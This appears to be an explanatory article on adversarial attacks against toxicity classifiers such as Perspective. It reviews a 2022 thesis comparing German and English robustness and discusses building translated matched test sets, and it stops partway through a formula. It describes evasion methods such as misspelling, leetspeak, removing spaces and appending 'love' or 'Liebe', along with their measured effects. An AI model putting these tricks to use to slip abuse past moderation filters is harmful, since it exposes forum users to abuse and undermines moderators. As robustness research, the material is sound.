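# Testing whether toxicity classifiers are easier to fool in German than in English

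## Toxicity classifiers, attacks on them, and what "lower-resource" means for German

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score or a label for abusive, hateful or rude language. News sites and forums use such models because they receive more comments than their moderators can read, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse a body of text contains. Some people get abuse past these models by misspelling an insult or padding it with friendly words. Most research on such evasion concerns English. A 2022 bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich used nine translated sentences to test whether German classifiers are easier to fool than English ones. The usual reason to expect this is that German is a "lower-resource" language, a term with more than one meaning.

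### From text to flag

To build a classifier, developers collect comments, have people label them as toxic or harmless, and train a model to reproduce those labels on new text. The trained model gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A higher score means readers are more likely to see the comment as toxic. The site's operator picks a threshold, and the software flags every comment that scores at or above it.

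Suppose a reader posts "Only an idiot would publish this" and the classifier gives it a score of 0.86 (all numbers here are invented). The site's threshold is 0.7, so it flags the comment. The reader posts it again with "idoit" for "idiot", and the score falls to 0.64. The score drop is 0.86 − 0.64 = 0.22, and the site no longer flags the comment, although the insult is still obvious. A milder comment that falls from 0.72 to 0.67 also goes unflagged, after a drop of only 0.05. A harsher comment that starts at 0.97 can drop by 0.22 and still be flagged at 0.75.

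Thresholds differ from site to site. *Toxic Comments*, the Coral Project's documentation for its commenting system, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it goes to a moderator instead of being published. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests 0.85 for warning the author and 0.9 for alerting moderators. The invented comment at 0.86 would trigger a warning under either setting, but if its author left it unchanged, only Coral's default would send it to a moderator.

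### Perspective

Much of the published work on attacks concerns Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective is an API, an interface through which a site's software sends text to Jigsaw's servers and gets scores back. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

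Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone ...". Besides the main Toxicity score, Perspective offers scores for Severe Toxicity, Insult, Profanity, Identity Attack, Threat and Sexually Explicit. Identity Attack covers negative or hateful comments that target people because of who they are. Wunderlin used it in the Zurich thesis, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (2022), because it is the closest of these attributes to hate speech. Jigsaw lists 18 languages in which Perspective works. Eleven are European, including English and German, and the other seven include Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

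Studies of Perspective often use a threshold of 0.7, which has no firmer basis than being the default in the demonstration on Perspective's website. Wunderlin chose 0.65 after comparing results at several values, and Hartmann and colleagues call thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc. They also point out that the scores are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to 70 per cent of readers objecting or to any other real-world quantity. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, probably a far higher share than in a real comment section.

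Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of English prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Perspective scores are therefore safe to compare only if they were produced at about the same time. Even less is known about the German model. According to Wunderlin, in late 2022 Jigsaw was moving its languages to a new architecture but had not yet moved German, and it had never published which German data it trained on.

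Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026, so only existing users can score text until then. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study it. The archive will be of limited use for research on attacks, because researchers won't be able to get scores for newly altered sentences after the service closes.

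Platforms are replacing Perspective with several alternatives. Discourse staff direct their customers to workflows in which an AI model sorts the posts. OpenAI runs a free moderation service for text and images. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI claims that the service's scores reflect the likelihood that a text belongs to a category, and that its accuracy improved most in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind the service's fixed name, which would bring back the problem of silent retraining. Google still offers a classifier. Its "Toxic" category, as described in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, covers "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" content, which is the first half of Perspective's definition.

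Other replacements are open models that a platform can run on its own machines. On its *Coop for Kyodo* page, ROOST announces one of the newest, Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral. Hartmann and colleagues name Detoxify as the most used open alternative to Perspective, but its seven languages do not include German. Other open classifiers do cover German. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, tested eight open classifiers, including one for German alone, one that covers German among nine languages, and one that supports 102 languages.

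### Attacks

An attack is a change to a toxic text that is meant to lower its score while people can still read it as toxic. Removing the abuse doesn't count, because a low score would then be correct. Published studies use many variants, most of which fall into four kinds, shown here on a mild invented insult.

| Kind of attack | "Your plan is stupid" becomes |
|---|---|
| Character changes | "Your plan is stupdi" |
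| Changed word boundaries | "Yourplanisstupid" |
| Word substitution | "Your plan is brainless" |
| Added benign text | "Your plan is stupid, have a lovely day" |

Character changes work because many models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, in which a common word is often a single piece. A misspelt word breaks into fragments that were rare in the model's training data, and what the model learned about the whole word no longer applies. According to Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, this weakness has led developers to try models that work on single characters or bytes, such as the newer Perspective architecture. Changing word boundaries has a similar effect on a larger scale, since a sentence without spaces is one long unfamiliar string.

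Word substitution is harder for the attacker, who has to find another word that carries the insult and that the classifier is less likely to recognise. The other three kinds of attack don't depend on meaning, so a simple script can produce them. Automatic tests therefore tend to use spelling and spacing changes.

An attack can add benign text and leave the insult's words intact. In a 2018 study of English classifiers, *All You Need Is "Love"*, Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces from hateful sentences and added the word "love" at the end. They argued that the attack works because the models classify a text as a whole, which lets friendly words offset hateful ones, even though any amount of hate speech should be enough to flag it. Wunderlin reused their six attacks on German, replacing "love" with "Liebe".

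Classifiers also flag harmless text as toxic. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) put "not" in front of offensive words in English comments and found that Perspective still tended to score the results as toxic. In their example, "not an idiot" scores 0.932. Such errors let no abuse through, so they are not attacks as defined here, but they suggest that the score depends more on single words than on the meaning of the sentence. Alexiou and Mertoguno also doubt that training on altered text can fix these errors, because each offensive word has too many possible variants.

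### Robustness and accuracy

Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps making correct decisions when someone alters texts to fool it. A classifier can be accurate on clean (unaltered) text without being robust. For example, one hypothetical classifier might flag 90 of 100 toxic comments when they are clean, but only 45 of those 90 after an attack. Another might flag only 70 of the same 100 clean comments but still flag 63 of them after the attack, more than the first classifier does. The attack success rate is the share of flagged comments that are no longer flagged after the attack, so it is 45 out of 90, or 50 per cent, for the first classifier and 7 out of 70, or 10 per cent, for the second.

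The success rate excludes toxic comments that the classifier missed before the attack. A classifier that flags only a few blatant comments can therefore look robust. So can one that flags everything, because no attack changes its output, though it is useless in practice. Robustness figures should therefore appear alongside results on unaltered comments, including harmless ones. netidee's *Hate doesn't only speak English* (2025), a post from a project on hate speech in newspaper forums, likewise says accuracy is not enough and recommends altering the inputs, for instance by adding spaces, to see how the outputs change.

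### What German has less of

According to the netidee post, a low-resource language may lack unlabelled text, labelled text, or tools such as part-of-speech taggers. Research on attacks also needs attacked text, meaning altered versions of labelled toxic sentences. A language can have plenty of one of these resources and little of another.

German has a great deal of raw text. *Translate, then Detect* measures resources by the number of documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, and gives 427,700,394 for German. Of the 17 languages in its table, only Russian has more, with 605,468,615. Spanish has 405,634,303 and Amharic 280,355, so German has about 1,500 times as many documents as Amharic. English has even more web text, but the table doesn't include English, so it can't be used to calculate the difference.

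The difference is easier to see in the amount of labelled text. The English dataset sizes below come from Dan and colleagues, the sizes of the first three German datasets from Wunderlin, and GermEval's size from *Translate, then Detect*.

| Dataset | Language | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written) | English | 274,000 |
| Jigsaw comments (training part) | English | about 160,000 |
| LifeTox | English | 87,500 |
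| RP-Crowd (newspaper comments) | German | 85,000 |
| DeTox (tweets) | German | 10,278 |
| HASOC 2019, German part | German | 4,199 |
| GermEval 2018 (test part) | German | 3,398 |

RP-Crowd is about half the size of Jigsaw's set, but the other German datasets are much smaller. The totals in both languages also include harmless comments, and a classifier needs toxic examples to learn from. Wunderlin counted 39 comments as hate speech in a random sample of 850 from RP-Crowd, and 133 in a sample of the same size from DeTox. If those shares hold throughout, RP-Crowd has about 3,900 hateful comments and DeTox about 1,600. The RP-Crowd estimate is low because it counts only racism and sexism.

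German is also missing from some of the best-known shared benchmarks. The multilingual Jigsaw task covers Spanish, Italian, Turkish, French, Portuguese and Russian, and the 2020 edition of OffensEval covers Arabic, Danish, English, Greek and Turkish. Dan and colleagues list 15 dataset entries, of which six are only in English and none is only in German. But their table omits the German datasets RP-Crowd and DeTox, so it understates how much German data exists.

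German lacks a body of studies that use attacked text. Wunderlin writes that the large majority of research on attacks deals with English models and datasets, which is why the thesis covers German. Counts of attacked text mean little, because a script can generate any amount. Wunderlin made 15,300 altered German posts from 2,550 originals, while Alexiou and Mertoguno tested their method on 800 English sentences.

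German is thus lower-resource only relative to English. It has far more raw text than most languages, and netidee describes German hate speech detection as well researched for social media but not for newspaper forums. German's smaller supply of labelled data could matter less as platforms adopt models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges a text by a policy the platform writes and needs no new labelled examples for each rule. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better. Of the German datasets in the table, only RP-Crowd is clearly that large.

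## The 2022 comparison of nine sentences in English and German

Wunderlin's comparison of English and German was a short follow-up to her larger experiment on German alone. She took the method for that experiment, and where possible the code, from *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018), the English study behind the "love" attack.

### The English classifiers of 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two processed text as short runs of characters and were trained on Wikipedia comments. The other five processed it as words and were trained on tweets.

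The study measured performance with the F1-score. This combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a test set contains 40 hateful texts and a classifier flags 20 texts, of which 10 are hateful, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1-score is 0.33. A classifier that flags no hateful texts has an F1-score of 0.

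Before any attack, the classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar data. The six classifiers with two classes had F1-scores, averaged over both classes, between 0.70 and 0.86 on texts from the same source as their training data, but none scored above 0.51 on texts from other sources. Gröndahl and colleagues got similar results when they trained the different designs on the same data, so they concluded that data and labels matter more than design. English and German classifiers usually have different training data, so any difference between them is hard to attribute to the language.

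Two of the six attacks changed words, by swapping letters inside them (typos) or by replacing letters with similar-looking digits (leetspeak). Two changed word boundaries, by inserting spaces into words or removing all spaces. The last two added 10 to 50 harmless words to the end of the text, either common English words or words typical of the non-hateful training texts. The table gives F1-scores for the hateful class only.

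| Attack | Two character-based classifiers | Five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Typos | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Leetspeak | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Common words added | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.50 |

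Gröndahl and colleagues called all the classifiers brittle. The word-based ones did worst because they have a fixed vocabulary and replace every unknown word with the same placeholder. A sentence without spaces becomes a single placeholder, so its classification depends on whether the classifier associates that placeholder with hate. Adding "love" as well lowered the word-based classifiers' scores to 0.01 or less, and the character-based classifiers' scores to 0.52 and 0.55.

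Training on altered texts restored much of the performance lost to most attacks. It hardly helped the word-based classifiers when the attack removed the spaces, because they treat each run-together sentence as a single word that was not in their training data.

### The main experiment on German

Wunderlin tested Perspective, using its Identity Attack score with a threshold of 0.65, and HateMonitors. A research team had built HateMonitors for HASOC 2019, a competition in detecting hateful and offensive posts in English, Hindi and German. The system came first in the German task of separating offensive posts from harmless ones, and second in sorting the offensive posts into hateful, offensive and profane.

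She took 850 texts from each of three German datasets (HASOC 2019, DeTox and RP-Crowd), and 213 of the 2,550 texts counted as hate speech. Four of her six attacks (typos, leetspeak, inserted spaces and removed spaces) match the 2018 list. She replaced the list's other two attacks, which add many words, with one that puts spaces between all the letters and one that removes the spaces and adds "Liebe". She credits all six to Gröndahl and colleagues, but their six did not include spacing out every letter, and they tested the "love" attack separately.

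| Attack | Perspective, F1 | HateMonitors, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.249 |
| Typos | 0.241 | 0.167 |
| Spaces inserted at random | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| Spaces removed | 0.165 | 0.017 |
| Spaces removed, "Liebe" added | 0.128 | 0 |
| Leetspeak | 0 | 0 |
| Spaces between all letters | 0 | 0 |

Every attack lowered both scores, but the scores were low to begin with. HateMonitors' score of 0.249 is inflated, because Wunderlin counted posts that the system had labelled "offensive" as if it had labelled them "hateful". With only the "hateful" label counted, HateMonitors caught just one of the 213 hateful texts, for an F1-score of 0.009, which an attack could hardly reduce.

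Its developers had already reported an F1-score of 0.04 for German hate speech, against 0.28 for English and 0.29 for Hindi. They attributed this partly to the training data, because only 2.9 per cent of the German posts were hate speech, compared with 19 per cent of the English posts and 12 per cent of the Hindi ones. The gap between German and English is clear, but it is in accuracy on clean text rather than robustness.

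Perspective's scores suggest that it often could no longer distinguish between the texts once they had been attacked. With the spaces removed, more than 1,500 texts got the same Identity Attack score, 0.702169. Adding "Liebe" lowered that group's score to 0.070573, far below the threshold. This lower score was also given to 1,155 of the leetspeak texts and 1,655 of the texts with spaces between all letters. Wunderlin took it to be a default value and suspected that Perspective still had some equivalent of the placeholder for unknown words.

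She also altered the harmless texts, whereas the 2018 study altered only hateful ones. Her F1-scores therefore fall both when the classifier misses hateful texts and when it starts flagging harmless ones. Removing spaces made Perspective flag many more texts, most of them harmless, so its F1-score of 0.165 for that attack doesn't mean that it missed most of the hateful texts.

### The nine sentences

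The strength of these effects surprised Wunderlin. She asked whether classifiers had failed to improve since 2018 or whether German ones were "just lagging behind". She couldn't tell from the main experiment, which included no English text, so she repeated a small test from the 2018 study in both languages.

The test used nine English sentences from *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). They came originally from Perspective's own demonstration website, which offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. On 24 February 2017 the site rated them between 79 and 91 per cent toxic. Small edits, such as misspelling an insult or putting a dot inside it, lowered the ratings to between 2 and 20 per cent.

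Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same edits a year later and concluded that Jigsaw had updated Perspective, because the edited sentences scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Removing the spaces and adding "love" still brought all nine sentences below 0.40, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

The sentences are short political insults. S1 and S2 concern climate change, S3 to S5 call unnamed people stupid or ignorant, and S7 to S9 insult supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. S6, "It's stupid and wrong", is the only one not aimed at people. Wunderlin translated the nine sentences herself, as closely as she could. S6 became "Es ist dumm und falsch", and S8, "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron", became "Jeder der für Trump gestimmt hat ist ein Schwachkopf".

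She scored the clean sentences in both languages, removed the spaces and added the friendly word, then scored them again. She used the Toxicity score because it was the only one Perspective offered at the time of the 2018 study. The comparison involved two models as well as two languages. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) explain in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that Jigsaw had trained its earlier models separately for each language, and that the first launch of its new multilingual model left the existing languages as they were.

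The table gives all the scores. The 2018 columns are the results from Gröndahl and colleagues, and the others are Wunderlin's own.

| Sentence | German 2022, clean | German 2022, attacked | English 2022, clean | English 2022, attacked | English 2018, clean | English 2018, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| S2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
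| S3 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| S4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| S5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| S6 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| S7 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| S8 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| S9 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Wunderlin reports a mean score drop of 0.28 for English and 0.37 for German in 2022. The German figures in her table average 0.377, which rounds to 0.38. The corresponding drop for English in 2018 was 0.61.

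Wunderlin sensibly scored the English sentences again. If she had compared her German results with the 2018 English ones, German would have looked much more robust than English, even though most of that difference came from changes to the English model. Clean scores can also differ between studies. Alexiou and Mertoguno, whose web references date from April 2022, got 0.952 for S6 in English, while Wunderlin got 0.64. They wrote "It is" instead of "It's", which may explain some of the difference. Retraining may also explain some of it.

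Wunderlin points out that S1 strongly affects the German average. Its German score fell from 0.87 to 0.03, and without it the mean German drop is 0.32. The mean English drop stays at 0.28 without S1, so the difference between the languages shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.04. But there is no obvious reason to leave S1 out. The attack worked almost perfectly on it in German and only moderately in English, which is what the test was meant to detect.

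The German results also vary more. The English drops in 2022 range from 0.17 to 0.47. In German, S8 fell by 0.70, nearly as much as S1, while S4 rose by 0.01. Wunderlin writes in her discussion that only S1 fell by about 0.7, but S8 did too.

### The conclusion and its limits

When presenting the scores, Wunderlin says that the attack affected German slightly more than English, "but not by much". In the discussion, she instead says that the two models performed equally well. She concludes that the result refuted her theory that the German model is "simply less advanced" than the English one.

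"Refuted" is too strong, because the theory predicts a larger drop in German and the mean drop was larger there. To reject the theory on these numbers, she would have to show that the difference is too small to matter, but she gives neither a margin for that nor a confidence interval. The numbers don't establish that German is weaker either, since the attacked sentences average 0.53 in both languages.

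Wunderlin describes the test as a small qualitative experiment, meant mainly to gauge whether robustness differs much between the languages. She warns that Toxicity is Perspective's oldest and best-known score and may work better than Identity Attack, the score in her main experiment. She argues that her results support this, because the attack lowered most Identity Attack scores by 0.7 but lowered only S1's Toxicity score by that much. These drops are not comparable, though, because she measured the Toxicity drops from the clean sentences, while the Identity Attack scores fell by 0.6 to 0.7 when she added "Liebe" to about 1,600 texts whose spaces she had already removed. Her results therefore don't show whether the weakness that prompted her question lies in the Identity Attack score or in German. She would have needed Identity Attack scores for English to find out, and she didn't collect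 them.

Her topics for further research include whether models for low-resource languages are more fragile under attack, so she did not think the nine sentences had settled that question. The work is an unreviewed bachelor's thesis, but its table includes every score, so readers can check the averages.

To get from the table to her conclusion about the German model, a reader has to accept five assumptions:

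1. The translations are as insulting as the originals. Wunderlin reports no check by a second translator or by people rating the sentences.
2. A given score means the same thing in both languages. All nine clean sentences scored higher in German than in English, and Törnberg and Giordano, in *Toxic Bias*, report that Perspective gives German text significantly higher toxicity scores than other languages.
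3. The attack is equally strong in both languages. Removing the spaces has to disrupt a German sentence as much as an English one, and "Liebe" has to count for as much as "love".
4. Nine sentences are enough, even though a single one moves the German mean from 0.32 to 0.38.
5. Equally robust models are equally advanced, although a robust model can still be inaccurate on clean text.

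## Building a matched test set by translation

Wunderlin had 2,550 German posts, but she compared German and English on nine translated sentences. This was the right kind of comparison because every item in a matched test set has the same meaning and the same degree of toxicity in both languages, so different results can't come from different material. Translation makes such a set possible, but it also changes texts in ways that can look like a language gap (a difference in robustness between two languages).

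### Why separate datasets can't be compared

Datasets can differ widely even within one language. Of Wunderlin's three German datasets, HASOC 2019 contains Twitter and Facebook posts, many of them about refugees, Muslims and political parties. DeTox contains tweets from the first half of 2021, when the pandemic and the German election were common topics, and RP-Crowd contains comments from a newspaper's website. Their labels differ too. HASOC counts attacks on people for their political opinion or social status as hate speech. RP-Crowd has no hate speech label, so Wunderlin labelled a comment as hate speech if at least two of five annotators had marked it as racist or sexist.

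Her results varied with the dataset. On clean text, Perspective's F1-score for hate speech was 0.216 on HASOC, 0.312 on RP-Crowd and 0.465 on DeTox. Removing the spaces lowered the score by 0.10 on HASOC and by 0.20 on the other two. The attack seemed to do twice as much damage on those two datasets, even though the classifier and the language were the same. If HASOC had been in English, this difference would have looked like a language gap.

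Wunderlin attributes the higher scores on DeTox to its larger share of hate speech. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier flags 60 per cent of toxic texts and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 30 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.24 and its F1-score 0.34. If 160 are toxic, the same classifier flags 96 toxic texts and 84 harmless ones, and its F1-score rises to 0.56. HASOC's German and English training data differ even more in their share of hate speech.

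The source of the texts also affects a classifier's score. Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020), in *XHATE-999*, trained an English model on Wikipedia comments. Its F1-score on English texts was 0.88 for other Wikipedia comments, 0.50 for Twitter and Facebook posts, and 0.44 for Fox News comments.

### XHATE-999

Glavaš and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the language, so they built a matched set. It has 999 English texts (600 from Wikipedia, 300 from Twitter and Facebook, 99 from Fox News), each translated into German, Albanian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish. The researchers checked every original text by hand and replaced those that were a single uninformative word, were not in English, or depended on local knowledge or missing context.

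Native speakers of each target language then edited the output of Google Translate. They first corrected its mistakes. Then, if the translation was more or less abusive than the original, they changed it to match, even if that made it less literal. For a pun such as "Hildebeest", which merges Hillary Clinton's name with "wildebeest", they were told to invent a similar insult or use an ordinary one of the same strength. They were also told that about half the texts were harmless, so that they wouldn't make everything ruder or milder. The work took about 45 hours per language, or just under three minutes per text. *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) later added Spanish by the same method.

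Glavaš and colleagues trained multilingual models on English data only and tested them on all six languages. The table gives the best F1-scores of the stronger model, XLM-R.

| Source of the texts | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.892 | 0.832 |
| Twitter and Facebook | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| Fox News | 0.593 | 0.589 |

On matched texts, switching from English to German lowered scores by at most 6 points, whereas changing the source within English had lowered the other model's score by about 40. Comparing unmatched datasets could therefore easily hide a language gap of this size or show one that doesn't exist. The study did not apply any attacks, so these scores are for clean text.

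In 90 per cent of the cases where a model classified the English text correctly and its translation wrongly, the error was a failure to flag abuse. Many of these texts contained idioms ("bird brain"), misspelt insults ("id1ot"), or words whose usual meaning is harmless. Glavaš and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' failure to connect the translated insult with the English one. Another explanation is that some translations were no longer abusive, in which case the model was right not to flag them. The study can't rule this out, because only the translators judged how strong the translations were, and they could see the English.

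Few other sets would work better. TextDetox has about 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages, including German, but each pair is a toxic sentence and a neutral rewrite in the same language. RTP-LX is better suited to comparing languages. According to Dan and colleagues, people adapted more than 1,000 prompts to each of 28 languages, and native speakers annotated the results for insults, identity attacks and other harms. But the prompts are openings for a language model to continue, not finished comments. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) tests classifiers in ten languages, including German.

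### How translation changes a text

The most damaging error for a matched set is a lost or softened insult, because attacks are meant for toxic texts. Glavaš and colleagues also ran a list of abusive English words through Google Translate, without correcting the output, to help find abusive text in other languages. The German list had "Schraube" (a metal screw) for "screw", "fröhlich" (cheerful) for "gay" and "täuschen" (to deceive) for "fool". Whole sentences give a translation system more context than single words, but they can be mistranslated too. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, note that translation systems have probably seen little offensive language in training, and that the misspellings and slang in online comments cause further errors. Implied abuse is even harder to translate. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for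 Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), on the colloquial English of Singapore, warns that it may be lost and is difficult to detect.

Nobody seems to have measured how often translation between English and German removes toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes deleted toxicity from added toxicity but concentrates on added toxicity because, in its developers' experience, users mind it more. That makes sense for a translation product, but deleted toxicity matters more for a matched test set.

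The best figures on added toxicity come from Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. They translated 472,991 English sentences about many kinds of people into 164 languages and searched the results for words on lists of toxic terms. None of the English sentences contained toxic terms, but between 0 and 5 per cent of the translations did, depending on the language. The figure was below 1 per cent for all but 13 languages. The upper limit is partly artificial, because the researchers dropped languages with more than 5 per cent, whose word lists they judged faulty. In one example, the system translated "gangly" as a Catalan word for "bastard", and in others it produced an obscenity that corresponded to nothing in the source.

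*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) found that translation added toxicity to up to 1.7 or 2.3 per cent of texts, depending on the detector, in a set covering eight languages. At a rate of 1 per cent, translating 500 harmless texts would produce about five toxic ones still labelled "harmless". Native speakers who read the translations would catch most of them.

Other changes leave the insult in place but make the wording unnatural. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes "translationese" as interference from the source language that produces structures a native writer wouldn't use. Translation also narrows the vocabulary. Seven of Wunderlin's nine German sentences rely on "Idiot" or "dumm" because their English originals use "idiot" or "stupid". Someone writing an insult directly in German might choose "Depp", "Trottel" or a compound such as "Vollidiot". A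 set translated from English will contain fewer such words than real German abuse does, and a classifier may handle them differently under attack.

Translation has introduced misleading patterns into other language tests. In XNLI, a model has to decide how two sentences relate. Translators worked on the two sentences separately, and *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) recounts that the translated pairs shared fewer words than the English ones, which created a false clue. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reviews several such cases and concludes that translation effects are systematic biases rather than noise. Using a larger test set therefore wouldn't reduce them.

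The biases from translation can be large. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied five English benchmarks translated by DeepL into 20 European languages. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after adjusting for oddities in the English and for whether the model could answer the English question. The errors mainly changed the models' absolute scores and had less effect on their ranking. By the same logic, a flawed translation may do little harm when researchers compare two German classifiers on it, but it matters more when they compare German with English, because only the German texts contain the errors. Thellmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which machine-translated tests overestimated models' abilities, so the bias can go in either direction.

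Finally, some references mean little in the other language, so Glavaš and colleagues removed the most local ones before translation. This made the texts easier to match but less typical, since much online abuse is about local politics.

### Two pairs from the thesis

Wunderlin translated sentence S9, "Screw you trump supporters", as "Scheiss auf euch Trump-Anhänger". The German wording is cruder, because it contains the word for "shit", while "screw" is a euphemism for a stronger obscenity. But the German meaning is arguably milder, since it amounts to "I don't give a shit about you", while the English is a direct curse. "Ihr könnt mich mal" might be a closer match, because it also leaves the obscene part unsaid. The spelling may matter too. "Scheiss" is standard in Switzerland, but writers in Germany use "Scheiß", and one form may be more common in a classifier's training data.

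Before the attack, Perspective gave the English version of S9 a Toxicity score of 0.74 and the German version 0.95. Perspective tends to score German text higher anyway, so this difference alone doesn't show that the German is harsher. But the nine sentences scored only 0.09 higher in German on average, and S9's difference of 0.21 is by far the largest, so the translation may be part of the reason.

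The mismatch also affects the result of the attack. The English score fell by 0.17 to 0.57, and the German score fell by 0.22 to 0.73. The German model did worse when measured by the drop in score, but better with a threshold of 0.7, because the attack then succeeded only in English. A harsher German sentence, which starts with a higher score, could explain both results.

The second pair is S3, "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" and "Sie sind liberale Idioten, die ungebildet sind". The insult translates well, but "liberal" changes meaning. In American politics it refers to the left, and conservatives often use it as an insult, while in Germany it is more likely to suggest support for free markets. "Linke Idioten" (left-wing idiots) would keep the target but would not be a literal translation. The German sentence also copies the English clause structure, where a German writer would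 more naturally put "ungebildet" before the noun. The gap between the clean scores, 0.85 in English and 0.96 in German, is about average, so it gives no sign of these problems.

### Building the set

The first step is to collect original texts, half in English and half in German. They should come from the same kind of source, such as newspaper forums, and from about the same period. One definition of toxicity should apply to all of them. The set needs harmless texts as well as toxic ones, and implied abuse as well as plain insults. For research on attacks, it should leave out any text whose author has already disguised a word. XHATE-999 contains misspelt insults, and a researcher who used them as clean text would measure the effect of a second attack on top of the first.

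Next, a person translates the texts or edits a machine translation of them. The two-step instructions from XHATE-999 are a good model, but they need a rule on forms of address. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for a 2021 competition on finding translation errors, classifies the wrong level of formality as a matter of style rather than a critical error. But in an insult, the choice between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie" can change how rude the sentence sounds. The translator also has to know whether to keep accidental spelling mistakes, because correcting them would make one version easier for the classifier to process.

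Software can help find errors but can't replace a second reader. Thellmann and colleagues had professionals mark the errors in 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages, including German. They asked four language models to do the same. GPT-5.2 came closest to the professionals, with an F1-score of 0.55, and the other three scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

Native speakers then rate how toxic each text is, without seeing the other version or knowing whether the text is a translation. This step would have shown whether "Scheiss auf euch" is harsher than "Screw you". All raters should answer the same question on the same scale, for instance from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). If one group rates the English and another the German, a difference in ratings may only mean that the groups use the scale differently. Bilingual raters can help to distinguish this from a real difference in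 toxicity. Each rates half the pairs in English and the other half in German, so the same people judge both languages but nobody sees both versions of a text.

Several people should rate each text, because raters judge toxicity in translation differently. Al Sharou and Specia asked three translators per language to look for critical errors in machine translations of 100 English sentences. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between two translators on whether an error had changed the text's toxicity ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Language models would be risky raters for this step. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) treats their response to translated wording as a bias that needs correcting, and that bias would affect only the translated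 version of each text.

Some pairs will end up with different ratings. The simplest remedy is to discard every pair whose average ratings differ by more than a limit fixed in advance, such as half a point. This is easy to explain, but the pairs that remain will mostly be plain insults like "idiot" and "Idiot", and the puns and idioms will disappear. The alternative is to keep all the pairs and allow for the difference in the analysis:

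D = a + b × r

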